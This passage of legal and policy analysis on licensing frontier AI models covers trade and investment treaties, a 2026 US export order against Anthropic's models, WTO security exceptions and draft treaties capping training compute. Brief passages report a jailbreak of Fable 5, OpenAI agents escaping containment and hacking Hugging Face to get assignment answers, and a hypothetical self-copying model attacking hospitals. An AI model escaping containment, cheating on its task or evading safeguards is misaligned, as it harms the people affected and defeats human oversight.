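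Theft is a serious worry with frontier models, because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its developer's controls. Most source-code clauses treat "access" and "transfer" alike, although the risks differ. Ruritania's officials could examine the code and weights on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. A clause that banned compulsory transfer but allowed supervised access would remove most of the risk of theft and still let a regulator inspect the model.

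### The American change of course

The United States did more than any other country to spread these clauses, but in October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for them in WTO talks, saying it needed room to regulate AI and other digital technologies. New Zealand also stopped negotiating them, after a tribunal on Māori rights found the CPTPP's protections inadequate.

The WTO talks on electronic commerce went on without the United States. In December 2024, China, the EU, Japan and dozens of other members submitted the finished agreement for adoption (*Incorporation of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce into Annex 4*, 2024). The agreement has no source-code clause, so a country could join it and still require every developer to hand over source code.

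The Trump administration is again seeking such promises from individual countries. Jamieson Greer, now the US trade representative, promised an "aggressive digital trade agenda" at his confirmation hearing, according to Public Citizen. The US reciprocal trade agreement with Malaysia, signed in October 2025, bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over source code "or other proprietary knowledge" to do business there. "Proprietary knowledge" could cover model weights much more easily than "source code" does.

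The United States, Canada and Mexico began a formal review of the USMCA in 2026, but no new digital rules had taken effect by 18 October, according to the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* kept by ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals. The tracker lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible outcome. Canada would gain most from a clear answer if it wanted to license models, because most of the leading developers are American and have rights in Canada under the USMCA. The EU has no comparable agreement with the United States.

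A company cannot enforce a source-code clause itself. The EU–Singapore agreement gives private persons no rights. The CPTPP largely adopted the text of the *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016), which bars members from letting companies sue another member in domestic courts for breaching the agreement. The Freedonian company would have to persuade its government to bring a case.

### When the developer can sue

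Investment treaties typically promise foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment" and compensation for expropriation, and the company itself can usually take the host government to arbitration. Tribunals normally award money rather than order a regulator to issue a permit, but a large enough claim might frighten a small country into issuing one.

To bring a claim, the company must have an investment in Ruritania. A developer that serves Ruritanians from computers in Freedonia may not have one, but a developer that has built a data centre in Ruritania does. If the AI office refused the second developer's model, that developer could claim *indirect expropriation*, which means that a government destroys nearly all of an investment's value while leaving the owner in possession. The claim would be weak if the data centre could still run other models.

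Governments have generally won when they acted on scientific evidence and followed a fair procedure. Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed about $970 million from the United States after California banned a petrol additive that was polluting groundwater. The tribunal rejected the claim in 2005, holding that a non-discriminatory rule with a public purpose is not expropriation if the government follows due process, unless the government had given the investor specific commitments. In 2010 another tribunal rejected Chemtura's claim against Canada, which had cancelled the company's permission to sell a pesticide.

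In 2016, Philip Morris lost an investment treaty claim against Uruguay over rules that included health warnings covering 80% of each cigarette pack. Uruguay had not studied every measure itself, but the tribunal let it rely on the evidence behind the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. An AI treaty could help a country defend its AI rules in the same way. If the treaty's parties had agreed that models trained with more than 10^26 operations need testing before release, a tribunal would find it harder to call that country's permit requirement for such models arbitrary.

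Governments have lost investment cases over permits when they broke assurances or refused for reasons unrelated to the law's purpose. In 2000 Metalclad won about $16.7 million from Mexico because a town refused a building permit for its waste site after federal officials had assured the company it could go ahead. In 2003 Tecmed won $5.5 million from Mexico, which had refused to renew its landfill licence mainly because of local opposition. In 2015 Bilcon won its case against Canada after a review panel opposed its quarry based on "community core values", a test the company could not have known it had to meet.

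Ruritania's AI office could therefore refuse a model that gave useful help with a biological weapon, and would probably win if the developer sued. Its case would be much weaker if a minister had promised the permit in writing to attract the data centre, or if the office refused because voters disliked foreign AI. A refusal by vote of Congress, as Jayapal's charter plan allows, would invite a claim like Bilcon's. Tribunals don't have to follow each other's decisions, so even a careful regulator runs some risk of losing.

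### Carve-outs

Newer treaties limit these claims. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA)* lists investment and dispute settlement among the USMCA's changes from NAFTA, the agreement it replaced. An American developer whose model Canada refused could not bring an investor claim under the USMCA. Against Mexico, most American investors can claim for discrimination against an established investment or for outright seizure, but not for indirect expropriation or unfair treatment. Some investors with government contracts in sectors such as oil and telecommunications keep wider rights.

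Under the CPTPP, non-discriminatory measures to protect health or safety are not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". A government also does not breach the duty of fair treatment merely by disappointing an investor's expectations. CPTPP members can bar investor claims against tobacco controls entirely, and Ruritania could ask for the same option for AI safety permits in its next agreement. Freedonia would probably want a condition that the permits do not discriminate, since investors would otherwise also lose their protection against a biased AI office.

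A general exception for environmental or safety measures may not spare a government from paying compensation. Colombia restricted mining in a high-altitude wetland where the Canadian company Eco Oro had a gold concession, and relied on an environmental exception in its trade agreement with Canada. In 2021 most of the tribunal decided that the exception let Colombia take the measure but did not excuse it from paying compensation. The tribunal awarded Eco Oro nothing in 2024, because the company had not proved its loss. A government can reduce this risk by negotiating a clause that explicitly rules out compensation for such measures.

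Older treaties often have none of these limits, and a company may be able to use one by owning its investment through a subsidiary in a country that is party to it. Philip Morris tried this against Australia, moving its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after the government announced plain packaging for cigarettes. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of process, because the dispute was foreseeable when the company restructured. A developer that had set up the same structure years before Ruritania proposed its permit would have a much better chance of being heard.

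## When may a country cut off other countries' access to models and chips?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

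On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 globally (Fortune, 2026).

WTO rules restrict a country much less when it keeps its own models in, as the United States was doing, than when it keeps foreign models out, as Ruritania's permit might. A government can almost freely cut off foreign access to a model hosted on its territory, but it needs an exception to withhold chips, because they are goods. Governments usually cite the national security exception, and WTO members disagree about who decides whether it applies.

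### A licence without an AI law

The Commerce Department imposes export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes a rule that names the controlled item, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department has already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

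The June letter made it unlawful to supply the two models to foreigners until an official gave permission, as a licensing law would have. But no statute set out which safety tests the models had to pass or how long officials could take to decide. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) also reported his warning that developers who stay out of the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

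An export control is still a poor substitute for a safety licence. It doesn't cover training, and Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on nationality, so a future order might cut off only foreigners and leave Americans exposed to the danger that prompted it.

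### Was the letter lawful?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied on a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when the risk of this is unacceptable, and on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear some basis, but finds no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreigners worldwide.

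Anthropic disputed the facts. It understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

There is also serious doubt about whether using a model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The rules on foreigners inside the United States apply only if the company "releases" technology or source code to them, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who types a question and reads the answer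 receives neither.

The department could answer that a rival can copy a model by sending it millions of questions and training another model on the replies, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from this kind of control. Rozenshtein, however, finds the government's authority "plausible". Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they explain how to build a cyberweapon. That would support blocking those answers, but not all foreign use unless the company's filters didn't work. The department's clearest case was for cutting off foreign employees who handled the model's weights, though they may have included people needed to fix the problem.

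No court ruled on any of this. Legion, an American legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. The government can therefore send a similar letter to another developer, and the same doubts would apply.

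The bureau has since gained a stronger legal basis for restricting access to chips. Under a rule in force since 19 November, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. The rule controls remote computing through the sale of the chip, which is plainly an export, so the bureau doesn't have to argue that a customer's online session is an export. The same rule removed AI model weights from the list of controlled items. The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce the control.

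### Exports of goods and exports of services

Article XI of GATT, the WTO agreement on goods, forbids members to ban or restrict exports to one another, including through export licences, but allows duties and other charges. In the 1980s Japan pressed its manufacturers not to sell chips abroad below cost, and the European Community complained. In 1988 a GATT panel found that this pressure was an export restriction even though no law banned the sales. It also found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences broke Article XI.

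The November rule therefore needs a defence. Besides its provisions on data centres, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. All five countries are WTO members. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The bureau could argue that it can supervise American companies more easily, but a Malaysian data centre company with good records might fairly ask why it needs a licence when an American company operating nearby does not.

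GATS, the agreement on services, has no equivalent of Article XI. Its main duties protect foreign services and their suppliers. If Ruritania orders its own developer to stop serving Freedonia, the Freedonians who lose the model are customers, so those duties give them little help. Freedonia might have a case on behalf of its nationals working in Ruritania. If a Freedonian engineer sells software design there but is barred from using a model that local competitors use, Freedonia could argue that Ruritania treats foreign suppliers worse than its own. This argument works only if Ruritania has opened the sector to foreigners who come to work there.

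Whether a model is a good or a service matters more for exports than for imports. Trade law limits import restrictions on both, but its general ban on export restrictions covers only goods. If Ruritania stops its developer from sending Freedonia a file containing the model's weights, Freedonia will want the panel to treat that file as a good.

### Who judges a country's security?

Article XXI of GATT lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in other goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Article XIV bis of GATS has almost the same list for services. Both articles also permit action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace. Ruritania could use this last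 exception if the Security Council ordered every country to withhold chips from unlicensed developers, but not if an ordinary AI treaty required it.

No WTO panel had interpreted Article XXI, the security exception, before 2019, according to teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025). In the case decided that year, Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia answered that the exception was "self-judging", meaning that a country only had to invoke it and no panel could review that decision. The United States supported that reading.

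The panel in Russia–Traffic in Transit disagreed, holding that a panel must decide for itself whether a war or emergency exists and whether the country acted during it. An emergency can be armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or general instability in or around a state, but ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough. A country may define its own essential security interests, as long as it does so in good faith and doesn't relabel a trade concern as a security one. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more the country must explain. The measure must also meet what the panel called "a minimum requirement of plausibility" (*The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019). Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had involved armed conflict since 2014 and the transit limits were a plausible response.

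Later panels used the same approach and showed that a government could lose. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in 2017. In 2020 a panel accepted that this was an emergency that justified stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it did not accept that the emergency justified failing to prosecute a pirate channel that copied the broadcaster's programmes, because prosecution would not have required contact with Qatar.

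In December 2022, WTO panels rejected American security defences for tariffs on steel and aluminium and for a rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The steel panels required an emergency comparable in gravity to war and found that a worldwide glut of steel did not qualify. The Hong Kong panel required a near-breakdown in relations and noted that the two sides were still trading and cooperating. The United States appealed the rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the cases, so the rulings never took effect.

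The American argument has some merit. The words "which it considers" could apply to the entire clause, including the list of circumstances, and few governments would let a WTO panel overrule their intelligence services. The panel answered that this reading would make the list pointless, which seems right for the WTO text. But several newer agreements, including the USMCA and the CPTPP, drop the list and let a country take the measures it considers necessary for its essential security, with no mention of arms or emergencies. Canada would therefore have had little chance of overturning the June order under the USMCA, even though one of the companies hurt by the order employed Canadians.

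### Would a cyberattack or a runaway model count?

Lutnick's stated reason fits the WTO list fairly well for some users. Selling a foreign military intelligence service access to a model could count as supplying a military establishment. Canadian developers of legal software don't supply any military, so for them the United States would have to argue that it couldn't separate dangerous users from harmless ones. Since the test requires only that the measure be plausible, that argument might succeed. It would be weaker if other public models offered the same help, as Anthropic maintained.

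If no military customer is involved, a government would have to show an emergency in international relations. A series of state-backed attacks on power stations could qualify, particularly if the two governments had expelled each other's diplomats. A model's ability to carry out such attacks is harder to present as an emergency, because it can exist while every country involved is on good terms. The 2022 panels would probably have doubted that it was one.

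Loss of control fits worst of all. Suppose a Ruritanian model copies itself onto servers in ten countries and starts shutting down hospitals. The resulting crisis between governments might well count as an emergency. But Ruritania would want to stop exports before that happened, when it had only a worrying test result and no hostile state to point to. It would do better to rely on the general exception for protecting life, which doesn't require an emergency but has a stricter test of necessity.

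A court ruling is unlikely soon. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organisation was the wrong place to discuss national security. Other governments have instead responded to the June order by looking for alternatives. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had suffered from losing the models. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* reported that the order strengthened calls in India for domestic models and computing infrastructure.

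The June order showed that a government can get a hosted model switched off worldwide within hours, so an AI treaty that included this power could be enforced quickly. The order also gave other countries a reason to demand guaranteed access before they agree to depend on American models. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised peaceful nuclear trade in return. An AI treaty may need a similar promise, but the order made such a promise from the United States harder to believe.

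### Chips only for countries with comparable laws

Senator Sanders's bill to halt data centre construction, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, U.S. Senate, 2026), would also restrict exports. The Commerce Secretary would have to stop exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country that "does not have in effect statutes or regulations that are comparable" to certain American laws, which Congress hasn't passed yet. Those laws would require federal approval of AI products before release, but they would also have to share AI's profits with workers, let communities veto data centres, and ensure that new data centres create union jobs and don't raise anyone's electricity bill.

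The bill resembles Belfield's proposal to let only countries with a certified regime import advanced chips, except that one country alone would set the conditions. It would breach Article XI of GATT because it bans exports of goods, and it would also raise a problem under the most-favoured-nation rule. In 1952 a panel found that Belgium had broken that rule by exempting goods from a charge if they came from countries with suitable family allowances. If the bill became law, the United States would have to defend it under an exception to GATT. The closest precedent for that defence is a case about sea turtles.

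Turtles drown in shrimp nets that have no escape hatch. The United States banned shrimp from countries that neither required these hatches nor had a comparable programme, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In US–Shrimp (1998), the Appellate Body held that a country may, in principle, make access to its market depend on another country's policies. It also noted that the turtles migrate through American waters, so the United States had a real connection with what happened to them elsewhere.

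The United States still lost, because of how it had applied the ban. Officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the American one, whatever their conditions, and refused even shrimp caught with the right nets if the country as a whole lacked certification. The United States had negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the complainants. Caribbean countries got three years to adapt, while the complainants got four months. Countries that were denied certification received no hearing and no written reasons.

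The United States then changed its guidelines to accept any programme comparable in effectiveness, and offered to negotiate. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement before enforcing its rule.

S. 4214 has some points in its favour. Its standard, "comparable", is looser than "the same", and a model trained abroad can harm Americans at least as easily as the drowning of a sea turtle can. The bill would also stop Americans from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed the required laws, so foreigners would not bear the burden alone.

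The bill's conditions are its main weakness. The United States could argue that requiring approval before a model's release protects life, but requiring a country to regulate electricity bills does nothing to stop its models from helping someone make a virus. The ban would also start on the day the bill became law, with no time to adapt, no hearing and no duty to negotiate. A data centre that accepted every safety test would get no chips if its government lacked the right statutes, just as the United States once refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe methods because it came from countries the United States had not certified. Congress could fix most of this by limiting the conditions to safety, accepting different laws that are equally effective, and letting individual data centres qualify.

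As written, the bill would also do little to persuade governments to sign an AI treaty, because only their domestic laws would count. A country could sign a treaty, license its developers and admit foreign inspectors, and still get no chips because its laws didn't require data centres to create union jobs.

The bill is unlikely to pass before it lapses in January. Congress is much closer to passing three other chip measures. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, leaders of both houses have agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. These measures are aimed mainly at China, and they give Beijing no reason to adopt an AI safety law, because no such law, however strict, would satisfy them.

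### China's controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement

China has restricted exports of some AI technologies since August 2020, when it added speech synthesis, personalised recommendations and others to its catalogue of controlled technologies. Companies need a licence to transfer these technologies abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, was then under American pressure to sell the app's US business. The new entries meant it would probably need Beijing's approval to include the recommendation algorithm in the sale.

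The June order stopped foreigners from using two models, but the Chinese entries did not stop them from using TikTok. If Beijing restricted the transfer of frontier models in the same way and still allowed online use, ordinary customers abroad would lose little. Governments that want their own copy, so that no foreign power can switch it off, would be affected most. They could still use Chinese models that are already open, which may make them less willing to accept strict treaty terms in exchange for American models.

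Both countries' controls are unilateral. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the main attempt to coordinate controls on arms and on "dual-use" technology, which has civilian and military uses. Its 42 members agree on lists of items to control, including some chips and hacking software. The arrangement isn't a treaty. Each member puts the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant an export licence.

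Governments find the Wassenaar Arrangement easy to join because it leaves so much to their discretion, but adding an item to its control lists takes consensus. Russia is a member and can block any addition. China isn't a member, so even a unanimous decision to control frontier models would leave out the second most important country in AI.

In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members got round the veto by adopting matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States then waived its licence requirement for many exports of these items to countries with equivalent controls. Like S. 4214, the waiver depended on another country's laws, but those laws covered the same items and the same risk, and countries that qualified got easier trade rather than an exemption from a ban. Countries that license frontier models could similarly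 waive export licences for model weights going to any country that protects them equally well against theft and misuse.

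## What would the proposed AI treaties require a licensing law to contain?

The leading drafts of an AI treaty would require countries to control how developers train frontier models, whereas Ruritania's permit applies only when developers release one. The strictest draft would also ban large training runs, put most AI chips on an international register and restrict some research. Researchers wrote all of these drafts, and no government has adopted one. But they are the best guide to what a licensing law might have to carry out, because they specify limits, deadlines and powers that political statements leave out.

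### A ban on large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Their agreement sorts training runs by size:

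- Below 10^22 operations, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer's government must report the run in advance and give supervised access to the training code and data. Training may start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing, and either country can refuse.
- Above 10^24, training is forbidden.

Scher and colleagues set a lower limit, 10^23 operations, for further training of a finished model, mainly to cover models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had put the files of many online. Governments could not stop people from running those models, but they could stop large modifications.

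The agreement would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility declared to the coalition. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could not easily break the cap, because 16 H100s running at full speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

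The cap would not work for long without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, after about three and a half years, a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations using only 10^24. The coalition would therefore restrict research that improves training methods or makes the agreement harder to verify. A model licence wouldn't cover this research, because a researcher can publish a new algorithm without training a large model. Ruritania would need a separate law on research, which would be much harder to reconcile with freedom of expression than a permit for training.

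Scher and colleagues propose such low limits mainly because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, which they consider unacceptable, and because nobody can reliably predict at what size a model becomes dangerous. They want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise have to control its use as well as its training.

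They concede that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computing. They argue that superintelligence would be worse, because it might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. This is a good argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive for someone who doubts that it is close, because the monitoring would start immediately whether or not the danger was real.

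### The companion treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training as Scher and colleagues' proposal but different institutions. A new International Superintelligence Agency would approve training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. A council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would oversee the agency and decide by majority vote. Scher and colleagues' council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

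The two texts also differ on what happens if the agency does not reply. Under the companion treaty, a run may go ahead after 30 days without a reply, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. Scher and colleagues' agreement requires written approval before a run starts. Ruritania could comply with either text by requiring its own written permit for every run in this range, as long as the permit depended on the international decision. If its AI office could approve a run that the foreign inspectors had refused, Ruritania would be in breach.

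The companion treaty is more specific about domestic enforcement. It would require each country to have an agency that tells researchers which work is restricted, penalises those who do it and collects reports of accidental discoveries. Parliament would have to pass any laws needed for the penalties. Countries would also have to protect whistleblowers and make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against them, so that a company could not use one to stop an engineer from reporting a secret training run.

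Both drafts forbid the government itself to exceed the limits. Ruritania would therefore have to apply its law to its army and intelligence services, which many licensing laws leave out. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

### A pause that depends on tests

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder "conditional" treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Public AI safety institutes would test models above a compute threshold during their development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the country would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing each used.

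Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the compute threshold. In the earlier proposals they review, it ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, so a government that supports "a compute threshold" in principle could be agreeing to a rule that covers a handful of companies or one that covers thousands of small projects.

Testing during development would cover accidents that happen before a developer applies for a release permit. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI had not released the model involved, so Ruritania's AI office would have had no permit application to examine.

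The main objection is that the tests may not be good enough. As Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the result. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge proves little by itself. A model might answer biology questions well and still be no help to a novice trying to make a weapon.

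This makes the burden of proof important, and their proposal is unclear about it. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Suppose Ruritania's examiners run every test they have and still can't decide. Training would stop if the developer had to prove safety, but continue if the examiners had to prove danger. Ruritania would have to choose between these rules in its own law, and only the first would make continued training subject to a licence.

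### Licences in exchange for chips

Belfield's plan, in which national regulators license developers and an international agency checks the regulators, would also start with modest duties and add to them. Developers would first have to assess the risks before each large training run. A later stage would require approval, which Belfield compares to the permission already needed for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, without revealing the content of the work. Developers would also have to protect their models against theft, eventually including theft by foreign states.

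A separate chip agreement would enforce the plan. Chips go out of date so quickly that a country that can't get new ones soon falls behind, which gives it a reason to adopt an approved licensing law. Belfield thinks a chip register could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Scher and colleagues think tracking only new chips is not enough, because a country could train a dangerous model on old, unregistered ones.

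The plans also differ on which way the threshold should move. Belfield starts at 10^26 operations and expects the number to rise, so that the rules affect only the few largest developers. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let officials lower the cap if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous. Ruritania could not write one formula into its law that suited both plans.

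Belfield acknowledges that the chip agreement would encourage smuggling and could unfairly divide countries allowed to have the technology from the rest. He thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. The agency would then be easier to set up, but China would have no duty to license anyone.

### One model under several thresholds

Suppose a Ruritanian company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Its legal position depends almost entirely on which threshold applies.

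| Rule | Threshold | Size of the run relative to threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruritania's permit | 10^26 | Half | No permit needed |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Half | No duties |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 5 times | Notification, testing and risk control; no approval needed |
| Scher and colleagues' cap | 10^24 | 50 times | Training forbidden |

If Ruritania joined Scher and colleagues' agreement without changing its law, the company could start the run without telling anyone, and Ruritania would be in breach. Lowering the permit threshold to 10^24 operations would not be enough. The company would then have to apply for a permit, but the AI office could still approve the run, which the agreement forbids. Ruritania would need to require permits for training runs of 10^22 operations or more, a ten-thousandth of its current threshold, and ban runs of 10^24 or more.

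The register of chips would help Ruritania catch a company that never applied for a license. Performing 5 × 10^25 operations would take about 100 years on 16 H100s at full speed. To finish in 100 days, the company would need roughly 5,900 of these chips, or about 11,700 at half speed. A cluster that large would already be in a declared facility unless someone had hidden it.

The FRONTIER Act and the agreement also give different results if the company trained the model before the agreement took effect and now wants to improve it with another 6 × 10^25 operations of training. The act counts the original training and later modifications together, so it would cover the model, whose total would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Under the agreement, the company could add at most 10^23 operations, or 0.2% of what it used originally. A licensing law therefore has to copy the treaty's rule for counting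 operations as well as its threshold.

### Which duties do current laws and bills cover?

The table compares the strict drafts with the EU's law and two American bills. The last column relies on the summary by Sanders and Casar.

| Treaty duty | Domestic power needed | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap training | Forbid runs above a fixed size and stop those under way | No; officials can restrict or withdraw a model | No; only temporary emergency orders | Partly; ban and pause, but no fixed size |
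| Register chips | Make owners declare clusters and get approval to move them | No | No; it registers developers | No such duty in the summary |
| Report runs | Require plans, code and data before training | Partly; notice within two weeks, above 10^25 | No; report due by release, above 10^26 | Partly; agency monitors models at every stage |
| Admit monitors | Give international inspectors access to data centres and models | Partly; European evaluators only | Partly; private verifiers for the largest developers | Partly; federal agency only |
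| Punish violations | Penalise anyone who breaks the treaty's limits | Partly; fines for breaking the Act's own rules | Partly; fines, and prison for defying orders | Partly; up to 20 years in prison for breaking its own bans |

None of the three would fully meet any of these duties. The EU is closest on access to models, because its AI Office can already examine weights and hosting infrastructure. The EU can also revise its compute threshold, as Scholefield and colleagues note, but lowering it would only extend the testing and reporting duties to smaller models. The EU would need new legislation to ban a training run because of its size.

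The FRONTIER Act would be especially hard to adapt. The Under Secretary of Commerce could only raise its threshold, so Congress would have to lower it to a treaty limit of 10^24 operations. The emergency orders would not substitute for a treaty cap, because they lapse within months unless the Secretary of Commerce renews them, whereas a cap applies permanently and without any finding about the particular model. The orders also apply only to frontier models as the act defines them, so they could not stop the Ruritanian company's run of 5 × 10^25 operations if it took place in the United States.

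Representative Lori Trahan, who is rewriting the bill, could make it easier to adapt to a future treaty by letting the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest to the strict treaties in purpose, and its definition of superintelligence is similar to theirs, covering a system able to plan and carry out a catastrophe for humanity. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that an unfinished model had this ability. The treaty drafts avoid this problem by presuming that anyone who exceeds their limits without authorisation intends to build superintelligence. Congress could add a similar presumption to the bill, which would make it easier to enforce but would also punish developers of large models that turned out to be harmless.

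### When would the limits loosen?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed eight treaties, from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None included conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most instead set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Such conditions matter more for an AI cap than for most treaties, because each year the cap lasts may deprive countries of useful technology. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance. A condition should reflect the real level of risk, even when companies try to game it. It should also leave countries enough control over their own policy, let everyone verify whether it has been met, and have worked in earlier treaties.

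No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it reflects the risk poorly, and developers could spend the last year preparing for a huge training run. Progress in safety research reflects the risk much better, though experts may disagree about whether there has been enough. A period without AI accidents is easy to count, but a good record with small models is weak evidence that larger ones are safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause an accident.

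Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Scher and colleagues would keep their limits for as long as the danger lasted, potentially for decades. One possible condition for lifting those limits is a record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

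The choice affects who has bargaining power. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume large training runs can refuse every proposed condition and extension until the five years have passed. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the limits stay unless both the United States and China agree to relax them, so either country can keep them in place for its own reasons, even after the danger has passed. Finke's plan would be easier to sign, but it offers much weaker protection if the safety problems turn out to be hard.

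### Four months' notice or twelve?

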